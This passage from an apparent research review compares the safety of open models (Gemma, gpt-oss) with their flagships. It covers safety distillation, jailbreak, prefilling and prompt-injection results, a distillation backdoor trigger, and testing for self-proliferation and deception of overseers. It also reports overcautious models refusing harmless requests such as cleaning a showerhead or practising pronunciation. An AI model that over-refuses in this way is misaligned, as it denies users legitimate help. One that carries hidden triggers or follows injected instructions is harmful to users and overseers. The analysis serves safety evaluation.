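The other two students, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3-8B, are larger and come from a different model family with a different tokenizer. For example, SafeLM treats "ammonium" as one token, while Llama splits it into "ammon" and "ium". If training pairs tokens by position, every pair after that word will contain different pieces of text.

An older method called ULD pairs tokens this way. It also sorts each model's probabilities from largest to smallest before comparing them, regardless of which tokens they belong to. A teacher that gives "cannot" 90 per cent and "can" 10 per cent would seem to agree perfectly with a student that gives "can" 90 per cent and "cannot" 10 per cent.

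Shang and colleagues used a newer method, GOLD. It first groups tokens that cover the same text and multiplies the probabilities inside each group, so if Llama gives "ammon" 50 per cent and then "ium" 80 per cent, the whole word gets 40 per cent. It then directly compares tokens with identical spelling and compares the rest by their sorted probabilities.

| Student and training | Attack success rate before mathematics training (%) | After (%) | Share of SafeLM's advantage recovered |
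|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary safety training | 0.55 | 18.74 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B, on-policy with ULD | 1.05 | 23.58 | None |
| Llama-3.2-3B, on-policy with GOLD | 1.70 | 11.57 | 47% |
| Llama-3-8B, ordinary safety training | 0.47 | 16.66 | – |
| Llama-3-8B, on-policy with GOLD | 0.44 | 11.86 | 31% |

The last column repeats the earlier calculation for each student. The share falls from 60 per cent in SmolLM2 to 31 per cent in the largest Llama. On JailbreakBench, the largest Llama did slightly worse than its ordinary counterpart, by 18 per cent to 15. The Llama students differ from SmolLM2 in size, family and tokenizer, so the cause of the decline is unclear. Tokenizer differences should matter little for Gemma 4 and gpt-oss, which share all or most of their tokens with their developers' flagships.

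Putting more weight on the safety objective can make results worse. When Shang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B without the example answers, mathematics training raised the success rate of attacks on the model by 13.5 points instead of 9.9, and its average ability fell from 51.1 to 47.4 per cent.

Safety learned from text also carried over to requests with images. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that accepts images, ordinary safety training with images and also used SafeLM to train it on only text prompts. After further training on illustrated science questions, its attack success rate on requests with images was 8.8 per cent, compared with 33.3 per cent without the SafeLM training.

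### Harmful data and missing knowledge

Mathematics problems are a mild test because they were not chosen to undermine the model's safety. For a harsher test, Shang and colleagues replaced part of the mathematics data with harmful questions and answers from the BeaverTails collection, then tested SmolLM2 on 500 other questions from the same collection. With no harmful data, the attack success rate was 21.4 per cent for the on-policy student and 38.4 per cent for the ordinary one. With 10 per cent harmful data, the rates were 51.0 and 57.4 per cent. With 20 per cent or more harmful data, the two students were about equally unsafe.

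SafeLM held up much better, with a rate of 23.2 per cent when 20 per cent of the data was harmful and 40.8 per cent when 40 per cent was. The student had therefore picked up much of the teacher's resistance to accidental damage but little of its resistance to deliberate attack. This is a serious gap for an open model, because an attacker can choose all of the training data.

The same method can pass on a lack of knowledge. The teacher was a Deep Ignorance model, which O'Brien and colleagues had pre-trained without text on dangerous biology. The student, Zephyr-7B, had learned the subject. Shang and colleagues trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities on biology prompts, then compared it with a copy of Zephyr-7B treated with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a trained model's internal activity on hazardous text.

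| Model | Biology score before mathematics training (%) | After (%) | Average on four ability tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Ignorance teacher | 24.6 | 25.2 | 42.2 |
| Zephyr, RMU | 28.1 | 36.3 | 56.9 |
| Zephyr, distilled | 31.3 | 32.0 | 51.4 |

Guessing would score 25 per cent on these questions. RMU seemed to remove more knowledge at first, but much of it returned during the first pass through the mathematics data. The distilled student's score barely changed, but distillation had reduced its general ability somewhat. Before the extra training, it scored 17.9 per cent in mathematics, against 32.5 per cent for the RMU version.

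If this works on larger models, a developer could pre-train one small filtered model and use it to remove knowledge of a subject from larger ones, without filtering and pre-training each of them again. But the student was further trained only on mathematics, while O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models by training them on 305 million tokens of biology text. A student that still scores above chance may retain knowledge that such an attack could recover.

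### Models that teach themselves

Few developers have a safety-pretrained teacher, so several groups have tried using a safer version of the student as the teacher. ThinkSafe, described earlier, has a model write refusals under an added instruction, then trains the model on that fixed set of refusals. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a copy of the model with the added instruction as the teacher, but has the student write new answers throughout training.

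Across five models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, Fu and colleagues' method gave an average rate of harmful replies 4.7 points lower than ThinkSafe's, and reasoning scores 3.0 points higher. The gain was clearest against prefilling, an attack in which someone writes the first words of a harmful answer and lets the model continue, which is easy to do with an open model. The attack's success rate fell from 14.3 to 3.6 per cent in a small model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, and from 3.8 per cent to zero in Qwen3-1.7B. This fits the idea that on-policy training teaches a model to recover from a bad beginning. The method did less well against PAIR, an attack that keeps rewriting its request in response to the model's answers, and which succeeded more often than with ThinkSafe on three of the five models.

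In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) made the teacher by adding the refusal direction to the model's internal activity, whereas König and colleagues had subtracted it to weaken refusals. Teachers made this way refuse almost everything. One declined to explain how to clean a showerhead, and another, made from a different model, treated the question "Who is Larry Page?" as a request for help with something illegal.

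Li and colleagues restricted the reverse divergence to 50 tokens associated with refusal, such as "illegal" and "unethical", because a student that copied this teacher in full would be useless. They trained each student on just 100 harmful prompts.

| Model | Attack success rate before (%) | After (%) | Harmless requests refused before (%) | After (%) | Refused by the teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
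| Qwen3-4B | 2.9 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 96.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 94.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 99.9 |

The students picked up very little of the teacher's tendency to refuse harmless requests, though the 805 requests in the test were ordinary ones that few models would mistake for dangerous. The safety gains were large for Qwen and small for Llama. Average ability scores barely changed when the models always chose their most likely token, but with random sampling Llama-3.2-3B's average fell from 60.1 to 55.6 per cent.

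The results depend heavily on which tokens are chosen. When Li and colleagues used text from the original Llama-3-8B instead of the steered teacher to find the 50 tokens, they got mostly line breaks. Training on these raised the model's attack success rate on JailbreakBench from 1 to 75 per cent. The method also requires a model that can already refuse, so it wouldn't work on one that has only been pre-trained.

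Neither group reports checking whether the safety survives further training, as the test with mathematics problems did. Their results support on-policy distillation as a way to add safety efficiently, but don't establish that the safety lasts.

### How a cautious teacher causes over-refusal

A teacher can follow a written constitution instead of a short instruction or a steering direction. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a constitution to a copy of Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that accepts images, and used the copy as a teacher to correct the original. This student became safer but much less helpful. On one test, language models compared its answers with those it gave before training. The new answers won 64.5 per cent of the comparisons on safety and 25.0 per cent on helpfulness, where 50 per cent would mean no change.

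The constitution had made the teacher's answers short and cautious, and the reverse divergence amplified this by penalising the student for anything the teacher gave a low probability. Wen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the teacher before using it. Half of the recipe paired the constitution with the model's own earlier answers to preserve its normal style. For the safety half, they collected answers from larger models, including the closed GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, and had the small model rewrite them in its own style at its usual length. They also included 300 harmless requests that look dangerous.

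With this teacher, the student won 77.8 per cent of comparisons on safety and 81.3 per cent on helpfulness. On VLGuard, another test of safety, it scored 81.1 per cent, compared with 70.4 per cent for the original model and 91.7 per cent for the overcautious version. The win rates may be somewhat inflated, because GPT-5.4 was one of the judges and had also supplied some of the teacher's training answers.

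The student's published answers also show that it still over-refused. One user asked whether an object bearing an anarchy symbol could promote drug use. The original model correctly identified the symbol and said no, while the student didn't recognise it and suggested calling poison control. Wen and colleagues present this as an improvement, but it is hard to see why. A larger student, trained the same way from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had a similar problem. When a user sent a picture of a library and asked for help with English pronunciation, it first refused to help anyone practise in a library, then offered advice on practising elsewhere.

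Strauss and colleagues found another cause of over-refusal, which can arise even when the teacher is reasonable. The on-policy objective given earlier compares one token at a time. An alternative compares the probabilities of whole answers, which rewards the student for beginning answers in ways that lead to later agreement with the teacher. The two models agree more easily on refusals, which are short and formulaic, than on helpful answers, which can continue in many ways.

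In effect, the whole-answer version multiplies the teacher's probability for each first token by e^−D, where D is the divergence between the two models' continuations after that token, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the teacher begins a helpful answer 80 per cent of the time and a refusal 20 per cent. If D is 5 after the helpful beginning and 1 after the refusal, the adjusted probabilities are about 7 per cent for the helpful answer and 93 per cent for the refusal. The student then learns to refuse a request that its teacher would usually answer.

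Strauss and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-8B as the teacher. The teacher refused 17.5 per cent of the harmless requests in the training set, but the student came to refuse nearly all of them. The over-refusal also appeared when a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 taught the 4-billion-parameter one. Token-by-token distillation avoided it and moved Qwen's refusals towards the teacher's. Google's description of on-policy distillation for Gemma 2 matches this safer method.

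### From small teachers to flagships

None of these experiments reproduces the relationship between a flagship and the open model built from it. A flagship is larger and more capable than its derivative, but Shang and colleagues used a small, fairly weak model to teach students of its own size or larger. The largest language model they taught had 8 billion parameters, while the largest Gemma 4 has 31 billion and the larger gpt-oss has 117 billion. They also had only one teacher with general safety pre-training, because few such models exist.

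Some evidence suggests that a larger model's attitude to safety can pass to a smaller one through on-policy distillation. *Imprinting* (2026) describes distilling harm-avoiding and harm-accepting teachers into students through ordinary tasks. The students' attitudes shifted toward those of their teachers. This shift was consistent when the teachers were based on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, but less so when they were based on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral. The result therefore depends on the pairing of teacher and student. A shift in attitude also may not survive further training.

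On-policy distillation also passes on faults. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026) tested teachers that behaved safely unless a prompt contained a hidden trigger. With only 3 per cent of the data poisoned, the trigger made the student give harmful answers up to 70 per cent of the time. A developer that uses its own flagship has more reason to trust the teacher than someone who downloads one, but ordinary safety tests wouldn't reveal such a trigger.

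The method needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student writes. Google and OpenAI have these for their own flagships, but an outside developer usually can't get them in full through an API. Shang and colleagues leave it to future work to develop a version that doesn't need these probabilities. Their method also needs prompts from the teacher's safety pre-training, which a flagship's developer would have only if it had done that kind of pre-training.

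That last condition may be the hardest to meet. In their publications on pre-training for these model families, Google and OpenAI describe filtering, but not adding the refusals and moral education that SafeLM learned from. If a flagship's refusals come mainly from post-training, the closest match in Shang and colleagues' experiment is the teacher with ordinary safety training. Its student also learned on-policy, but after the mathematics problems its attack success rate was 15.8 per cent, slightly worse than the 14.2 per cent for the model with no teacher.

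## How does the open model's behaviour compare with the flagship's?

The distillation experiments used small research models, so they only suggest how much of a flagship's safety reaches the open model its developer releases. A more direct check is to give both models the same requests and have the same grader judge the answers. OpenAI published such a comparison for gpt-oss. Google's Gemma reports don't contain one, and outside researchers have supplied only part of the comparison.

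### Refusing harmful requests

OpenAI compared both gpt-oss models with o4-mini and, for some tests, with GPT-4o. The closed o4-mini is generally less capable than o3, so it is an imperfect substitute for a flagship. Scores on the disallowed content tests are the share of answers that grading models judged not to be unsafe. On OpenAI's standard test, which covers eight kinds of request, the open models mostly scored within one or two points of o4-mini, and nearly every score was above 95 per cent. OpenAI's recent models do so well on this test that the company no longer finds it useful for measuring progress.

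A newer and harder test uses longer conversations that are closer to real use.

| Type of content | gpt-oss-120b (% not unsafe) | gpt-oss-20b (%) | o4-mini (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent hate | 89.5 | 90.1 | 83.2 | 88.2 |
| Personal data | 88.8 | 92.1 | 84.7 | 86.0 |
| Threatening harassment | 83.2 | 81.9 | 69.5 | 74.5 |
| Illicit sexual content | 91.9 | 85.2 | 85.7 | 92.7 |
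| Sexual content involving minors | 96.7 | 86.6 | 86.2 | 93.9 |
| Extremism | 93.2 | 95.1 | 93.2 | 91.9 |
| Threatening hate | 89.8 | 82.9 | 79.5 | 86.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 69.2 | 65.6 | 65.8 | 57.3 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 81.7 | 74.4 | 84.5 | 63.3 |
| Self-harm, stated intent | 95.0 | 89.3 | 86.2 | 84.9 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 91.0 | 89.9 | 90.1 | 73.5 |

gpt-oss-120b beat o4-mini in nine of the eleven categories and tied in one. gpt-oss-20b beat o4-mini in seven, and its only large shortfall was on violent wrongdoing, where it scored 10 points lower. The unweighted averages across categories were 88.2 per cent for gpt-oss-120b, 84.8 for gpt-oss-20b, 82.6 for o4-mini and 81.2 for GPT-4o.

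These results don't establish that the open models are simply safer. They came out about four months after o4-mini, so OpenAI may have improved its safety training in between. The score also doesn't penalise unnecessary refusals, and OpenAI's published tests of gpt-oss's default safety don't measure how often it refuses harmless requests. OpenAI doesn't report error margins, the number of conversations or the models' reasoning effort for these tests.

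The open models also did about as well as o4-mini against known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. Across four groups of harmful requests, gpt-oss-120b gave safe answers 97.9 to 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 96.0 to 98.2 per cent for gpt-oss-20b and 97.4 to 99.1 per cent for o4-mini. These are good results, though they cover only known techniques that OpenAI chose.

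### Obeying the right instructions

The open models did worse at following the instruction hierarchy. In these tests, a user tries to make the model break a rule set by a higher-ranking message, such as a rule against revealing a password.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b (% passed) | gpt-oss-20b (%) | o4-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the system message secret | 83.2 | 88.1 | 99.3 |
| Resisting a user who tries to override the system message | 78.0 | 63.9 | 91.7 |
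| Not saying a phrase the system message forbids | 91.2 | 79.3 | 93.7 |
| Not saying a phrase the developer message forbids | 90.9 | 66.1 | 91.2 |
| Protecting a password in the system message | 96.5 | 94.7 | 98.2 |
| Protecting a password in the developer message | 100.0 | 94.6 | 94.7 |

On the first test, gpt-oss-120b failed 16.8 per cent of the time, 24 times as often as o4-mini (0.7 per cent). The gaps between gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini were much smaller on the other tests, and gpt-oss-120b was better at protecting a password in the developer message.

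These failures matter most to companies that build products on gpt-oss. A company that discovers a new jailbreak might add a line to the system message telling the model to resist it. OpenAI warns that this may work less well with gpt-oss than with o4-mini. It notes that the company could fine-tune gpt-oss to resist the jailbreak instead, but that takes more work than editing a message.

### Bias and invented facts

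The open models and o4-mini had similar results overall on social bias. On the BBQ questions where the text doesn't give enough information to answer, gpt-oss-120b was right 87 per cent of the time, gpt-oss-20b 79 per cent and o4-mini 82 per cent. When the text did contain the answer, the scores were 90, 89 and 95 per cent, in the same order. The open models' slightly lower scores on the second set could equally come from weaker reading comprehension or stronger stereotypes.

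The open model fell further behind on factual reliability. OpenAI asked the models short factual questions (SimpleQA) and questions about people (PersonQA) without letting them search the web. It published the shares of right and wrong answers, which don't add up to 100 per cent, so the model presumably left the remaining questions unanswered.

| Test and outcome | gpt-oss-120b (%) | gpt-oss-20b (%) | o4-mini (%) |
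|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, right | 16.8 | 6.7 | 23.4 |
| SimpleQA, wrong | 78.2 | 91.4 | 75.0 |
| SimpleQA, remainder | 5.0 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| PersonQA, right | 29.8 | 15.5 | 35.6 |
| PersonQA, wrong | 49.1 | 53.2 | 36.1 |
| PersonQA, remainder | 21.1 | 31.3 | 28.3 |

OpenAI calls the wrong answers hallucinations and says the gap is expected, because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. This explains the smaller open model's results well, but only partly explains the larger one's. On PersonQA, gpt-oss-120b's share of wrong answers was 13.0 points higher than o4-mini's, while its share of right answers was 5.8 points lower and its share of unanswered questions was 7.2 points lower. So more than half of the gap comes from answering questions it would have done better to leave unanswered.

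Of the PersonQA questions that each model failed to answer correctly, o4-mini left about 44 per cent unanswered, compared with 37 per cent for gpt-oss-20b and 30 per cent for gpt-oss-120b. Post-training can teach a model to admit ignorance, and on this test the open models seem to have learned this less well. On SimpleQA, however, all three models nearly always guessed, and gpt-oss-120b left questions unanswered slightly more often than o4-mini.

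### Why some properties may carry over better than others

One hypothesis is that refusing a familiar kind of request takes less capacity than the other tasks. A model may recognise a request for bomb-making instructions from a few features and can answer with a stock refusal. Knowing thousands of facts about people requires a lot of storage, and following the hierarchy requires the model to track who wrote each message, notice when two conflict and work out which takes priority.

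If this is right, the smaller gpt-oss model should fall further behind the larger one on facts and the instruction hierarchy than on refusals, and on the whole it does. It scores an average of 1.3 points lower on the jailbreak tests, 3.4 lower on the harder test of disallowed content and 8.9 lower on the instruction hierarchy tests. Its share of correct answers on SimpleQA is less than half the larger model's.

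A simple shortage of capacity can't explain why the smaller model was better than the larger one at keeping the system message secret. gpt-oss-120b also isn't clearly weaker than o4-mini in general. It scored 57.6 per cent on HealthBench, a test of realistic medical conversations, while o4-mini scored 50.1. The jailbreak scores are also so close to 100 per cent that any difference would be hard to see.

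OpenAI may have given o4-mini more or better training on conflicting instructions. The company says more research is needed to understand why the open models follow the instruction hierarchy less well. It could test the capacity explanation by giving models of different sizes the same hierarchy training and checking whether the smaller ones do worse.

### What Google compares Gemma with

Google had people compare the first-generation Gemma models with Mistral 7B on about 400 prompts that tested basic safety. The win rates given earlier are for version 1.1. According to *Gemma*, the original release scored 58 per cent with 7 billion parameters and 56.5 per cent with 2 billion. Each tie counts as half a win, so the larger version 1.1 model scored 63.5 per cent by winning 51.5 per cent of comparisons, tying 23.9 per cent and losing 24.6 per cent.

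Results on the automated benchmarks were more mixed. The next table compares them with the scores for Gemma 2 on Google's model page for *Gemma*. Winogender tests whether a model links pronouns to the right person regardless of gender, and TruthfulQA uses questions that invite popular misconceptions. Higher scores are better on every benchmark except RealToxicity, which measures toxic language.

| Benchmark | Mistral 7B | Gemma 1.1 2B | Gemma 1.1 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 27B |
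|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, answer not in the text | 97.5 | 59.0 | 86.1 | 83.2 | 88.6 | 86.0 |
| BBQ, answer in the text | 84.5 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 69.3 | 82.7 | 86.9 |
| Winogender | 64.3 | 50.1 | 57.6 | 52.9 | 79.2 | 77.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 48.5 | 44.2 | 45.3 | 43.7 | 50.3 | 51.6 |
| RealToxicity | 8.4 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 8.3 | 8.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter Gemma scored worse than Mistral on three of these five measures, although human raters preferred its answers on safety. After the update to version 1.1, the 7-billion model's score on BBQ questions with no answer in the text fell from 92.5 to 86.1 per cent, while its score on questions with an answer rose from 72.0 to 85.1. The updated model may be more likely to give a definite answer, which helps only when the text contains one.

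Within Gemma 2, size helps most on measures that depend on understanding or knowledge. The smallest model trails the largest by 17.6 points on BBQ questions whose answer is in the text and by 24.3 points on Winogender. The toxicity score hardly changes with size and is slightly worse in the largest model. This is roughly what the capacity hypothesis predicts, though Google also trained the three sizes on different amounts of text.

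None of these tables has a column for Gemini. The first report mentions Gemini, but for its performance on MMLU, a test of knowledge. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes "major improvements in every category of content safety" over earlier Gemma models. It gives no numbers, so readers can't work out how large the improvement was or how far Gemma 4 still is from Gemini 3.

### An outside test of four Gemma generations

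Independent results broadly support the claim that Gemma 4 is safer than Gemma 3. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) self-hosted one model from each generation without an external filter. Mitra gave each model 400 plain harmful requests from HarmBench, then ran an automated search for prompts that would get past its refusals. An attack counted as successful only if a judge model found the answer both compliant and harmful.

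| Model | Plain requests, attack success rate (%) | Automated search, attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 5.2 | 21.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.2 | 19.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 11.3 | 33.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.6 | 12.3 |

The search figures are averages of three runs, and Gemma 3's best run was worse than any run of Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. Three runs are too few to establish statistical significance, and Mitra does not claim it. The models also differ in size, so Gemma 4's 31 billion parameters may partly explain its advantage. In a sample of 52 answers, a larger judge agreed with 74 per cent of the original judge's "harmful" labels.

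The search almost never got Gemma 4 to give harmful help with cybercrime, and never with chemical or biological weapons. It succeeded in 53 per cent of the cases about misinformation, compared with 80 per cent for Gemma 3.

Google published the same content policy for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, yet Gemma 3 gave in more often, so models under the same published policy can behave differently. Mitra suspects that adding image processing disturbed the safety training, though Gemma 4 can process images too. Google also changed its post-training methods between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, and the published results can't separate these possible causes.

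### Tests that include both kinds of model

Outsiders usually reach a closed model through an API that may have filters, so comparing it with an open derivative can mislead. Suppose each model complies with 10 of 100 harmful requests, and a filter stops eight of the closed model's harmful answers. The closed product then fails twice and the open model ten times, even though the two models behave identically. This test is fair for a customer choosing between the two products, but it is little evidence of what the open model inherited.

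*LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark based on US criminal law, includes several Gemini models and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma. For at least one Gemini 1.5 model, the researchers set the API's adjustable safety threshold to block nothing, which brings the test closer to a comparison of the models without added filters. Gemma was the smallest model tested, but it resisted attacks in every category of crime and outperformed much larger models. It refused 62.9 to 92.4 per cent of requests, depending on the type of attack.

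A small model can look safe because it is too weak to give useful harmful answers. The researchers checked for this and found that when Gemma did comply, its answers were about as specific as those of larger models, so they attribute its safety to its training. This is encouraging evidence that open models inherit safety practices, but it concerns an early generation of Gemini and a very small Gemma. A high refusal rate could also reflect excessive caution.

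For OpenAI, the closest official test comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes a September 2025 evaluation that used GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 as American reference models. With a common jailbreak, these models responded to 8 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 94 per cent for the most secure DeepSeek model.

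The 8 per cent figure is pooled, so it doesn't show how gpt-oss compared with GPT-5. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives a range of 5 to 12 per cent for the American models. If gpt-oss is in that range, it was at most 7 points worse than the best closed model. TechRepublic also writes that CAISI ran the models from local weights, which can't be right for GPT-5 because OpenAI hasn't published its weights. It is therefore unclear which filters were active.

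CAISI was more explicit in its later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which evaluated a Chinese open-weight model. For the safeguard tests, CAISI used the publicly available versions of closed American models, with their system-level safeguards switched on, but ran the open model on its own servers. CAISI warns that testing the open model through its developer's API might give different results. A similar comparison of Gemma with Gemini would need two runs of Gemini, one with filters and one without, to separate the effects of training and filters.

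Matching the flagship is also reassuring only if the flagship itself behaves safely. Giskard (2025), a company that tests AI models, found that every Google model it tested except Gemini 3.0 Pro resisted fewer than half of its jailbreaks, and one resisted only 27 per cent. All of Anthropic's models resisted more than 75 per cent. Giskard concluded that size and ability alone couldn't explain the differences between companies. If a developer's methods matter this much, an open model could inherit its flagship's weaknesses as well as its strengths.

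### Requests in other languages

Most of the results so far are for English or don't specify a language. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compared harmful requests in English with translations and with versions adapted to local cultures. On one of its test sets, the translated requests succeeded 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as the English originals against Gemma and three other open models. Llama was an exception and failed most often in English, but an English score isn't enough to judge a model's safety in other languages.

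Gemma's gap between English and other languages is consistent with the English-only post-training of its first two generations. Gemini may have a similar gap, so Gemma's doesn't necessarily mean that safety behaviour was lost between the two. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and Mistral Large across ten languages, but comparing these two models doesn't show whether Gemini is also weaker in other languages. The network also had no standard way of grading answers, which makes differences between languages harder to interpret.

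For gpt-oss, OpenAI reports general knowledge results by language, but not safety results. With high reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120b scored 84.6 per cent in French and o4-mini scored 87.4. In Swahili, the scores were 72.3 and 81.3. A model that understands a language less well may also fail to recognise harmful requests in it, or fail to give useful help. A paired test in Swahili would help show which effect is stronger.

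### Use as agents

An agent carries out tasks using tools, which exposes it to prompt injection through the web pages and emails it reads. OpenAI's published hierarchy tests cover only conflicts between users and higher-ranking messages, so they don't show how often a web page can hijack gpt-oss. gpt-oss-120b is about as good an agent as o4-mini, scoring 67.8 per cent to o4-mini's 65.6 on a test of handling shop customers' requests.

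In the hijacking tests of CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation, agents based on the most secure DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those based on the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. The published summary again gives no separate figure for gpt-oss. In the later evaluation, public hijacking attacks never succeeded against GLM-5.2, although it withstood CAISI's automated attacks less well than the closed American models did. An open-weight model can therefore resist hijacking well, but GLM-5.2 isn't derived from any of the flagships in the comparison.

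The lack of paired results matters more with Gemma 4, because developers have far more reason to give it access to real accounts than they had with Gemma 3. On a newer version of the customer-service test, the largest Gemma 4 scored 86.4 per cent and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 6.6 per cent. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* does not give a hijacking rate for either model.

A low hijacking rate wouldn't by itself show that Gemma resists attacks. Some attacks hijacked the small closed model Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite less often than the larger Flash, but Google attributed this to the smaller model's lower ability rather than greater resilience. An agent that can't follow complicated instructions will also fail to follow an attacker's. A fair comparison of Gemma and Gemini would therefore also measure how often each agent completes its user's task.

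## Is the open model tested as thoroughly as the flagship?

The missing comparisons between Gemma and Gemini would matter less if Google tested Gemma as thoroughly as Gemini before release. Google's account of its testing has changed. It presented testing of the first Gemma as stricter than testing of its closed models, testing of Gemma 3 as "streamlined", and testing of Gemma 4 as the same as Gemini's. It published its most detailed results for Gemma 2 and much less for the two generations since.

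### How Google tests Gemini

Google's account of Gemini 2.5, the generation before the one behind Gemma 4, describes how a flagship is tested. During development, Google uses automated tests to check whether each new version breaks the content policy, refuses reasonable requests or lectures the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most capable model of its generation, had 0.9 per cent fewer violations than Gemini 1.5 Pro in English text and 1.8 per cent more in replies to images. Staff then read the flagged answers and judged nearly all of them false alarms or minor violations.

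The automated attacks used in Gemini's safety training also serve as a test, called automated red teaming. Other Gemini models score the replies, and the attackers use the scores to improve their next attempts. These attacks drew dangerous content from Gemini 2.5 Pro 24.3 per cent of the time, down from 43.5 per cent for 1.5 Pro. Google also tests for prompt injection with a simulated email assistant. An attacker's email contains hidden instructions to send the attacker the user's passport number, and Google counts how often the assistant does so. Against 2.5 Pro, the best of three attack methods succeeded in 63.8 per cent of 500 scenarios, even though Google had trained the model to resist such attacks.

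Developers can end up training a model to pass the tests they know, so a group outside the development team runs separate assurance tests. The developers learn the general findings but don't see the prompts. The results go to Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, which helps decide whether to release the model. Google describes these results without giving figures, saying for example that the 2.5 models met or exceeded its launch thresholds for child safety.

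Dangerous-capability evaluations measure how much a model could help someone cause severe harm, or how well it could escape human control. Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" in four areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research and deception of the model's overseers. Each level has a lower alert threshold, meant to give early warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the levels, but it passed the alert threshold for significant help with serious cyberattacks. Google responded by testing cyber abilities more often and speeding up its work on protections.

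Independent groups also had several weeks to test Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose their own methods and could turn off the adjustable safety filters. In one exercise, specialists played attackers with a mission and limited resources, and the testers graded the resulting plans for feasibility. They found the model's advice too general to be enough for a malicious actor. The outside groups tested an early version, not the one Google released. Google reserves this programme for its most capable models. By mid-2025 it had not included any of the smaller closed Flash models, so lighter testing isn't limited to Gemma.

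### What Google published about each Gemma

The next table shows what Google published about each kind of test. "Figures" means at least some numbers, "outcome" means a result described only in words, and "mention" means Google said it ran the test but gave no result. A dash means Google's main documents on the model describe no such test.

| Kind of test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemma | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
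|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety | Figures | Figures | Figures | Outcome | Outcome |
| Automated red teaming | Figures | – | – | – | – |
| Assurance tests | Outcome | – | Outcome | Outcome | – |
| Weapons knowledge | Figures | Mention | Outcome | Outcome | – |
| Hacking | Figures | Mention | Figures | – | – |
| Acting autonomously | Figures | Mention | Figures | – | – |
| Outside testers | Outcome | – | – | – | – |

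In a February 2024 post, Google claimed a higher bar for the first Gemma. It didn't explain whether that meant extra tests or a stricter pass mark on the same tests. The safety results it published at the time were standard benchmark scores and human ratings. Outsiders can't check the claim, though it may well be true.

Gemma 2 is the only Gemma generation whose dangerous-capability scores Google published next to Gemini's. Some of the scores came from capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a practice server and find a hidden piece of information. Google later used challenge sets of the same size and type for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

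| Model | Easy challenges solved (of 76) | Medium (of 13) | Hard (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 28 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62 | 4 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 34 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74 | 11 | 1 |

Google allowed Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 30 attempts at each challenge and may have allowed the earlier models fewer, so the last row isn't strictly comparable. Gemma 2 was far behind Gemini 1.5 Pro at hacking but much closer in tests of self-proliferation, the ability to set up copies of an AI agent on other machines and acquire the resources to run them. Neither model completed any of the ten self-proliferation tasks, but Gemma 2 completed 22 of the 45 intermediate steps and Gemini 1.5 Pro 25.

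Google dropped most of this testing for Gemma 3. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* describes "a streamlined set of evaluations" and says Google reserves in-depth tests of dangerous capabilities for models that might pose a heightened risk. Human raters checked the models' answers to many machine-written hostile requests, and Google says the violation rate was low but doesn't report the figure. Because Gemma 3 had improved at science, Google also gave it multiple-choice questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, and judged its knowledge low. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a more demanding version of this test, in which experts also graded its open-ended answers for accuracy, completeness and practical usefulness.

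Google says Gemma 4 went through the same safety evaluations as "Gemini models", but it publishes less about the testing than it did for Gemma 3. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives no results for weapons knowledge, hacking or autonomy. It describes content safety results only for text and images, although three of the five Gemma 4 models also accept audio. Google's assurance tests of Gemini 2.5 covered text, images, video and audio.

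The claim is also ambiguous, because "Gemini models" could mean the smaller Flash models as well as Pro. Gemma 4 could have had every test that a small Gemini model gets without the outside testing that Google arranges for its most capable models.

### The case for lighter testing

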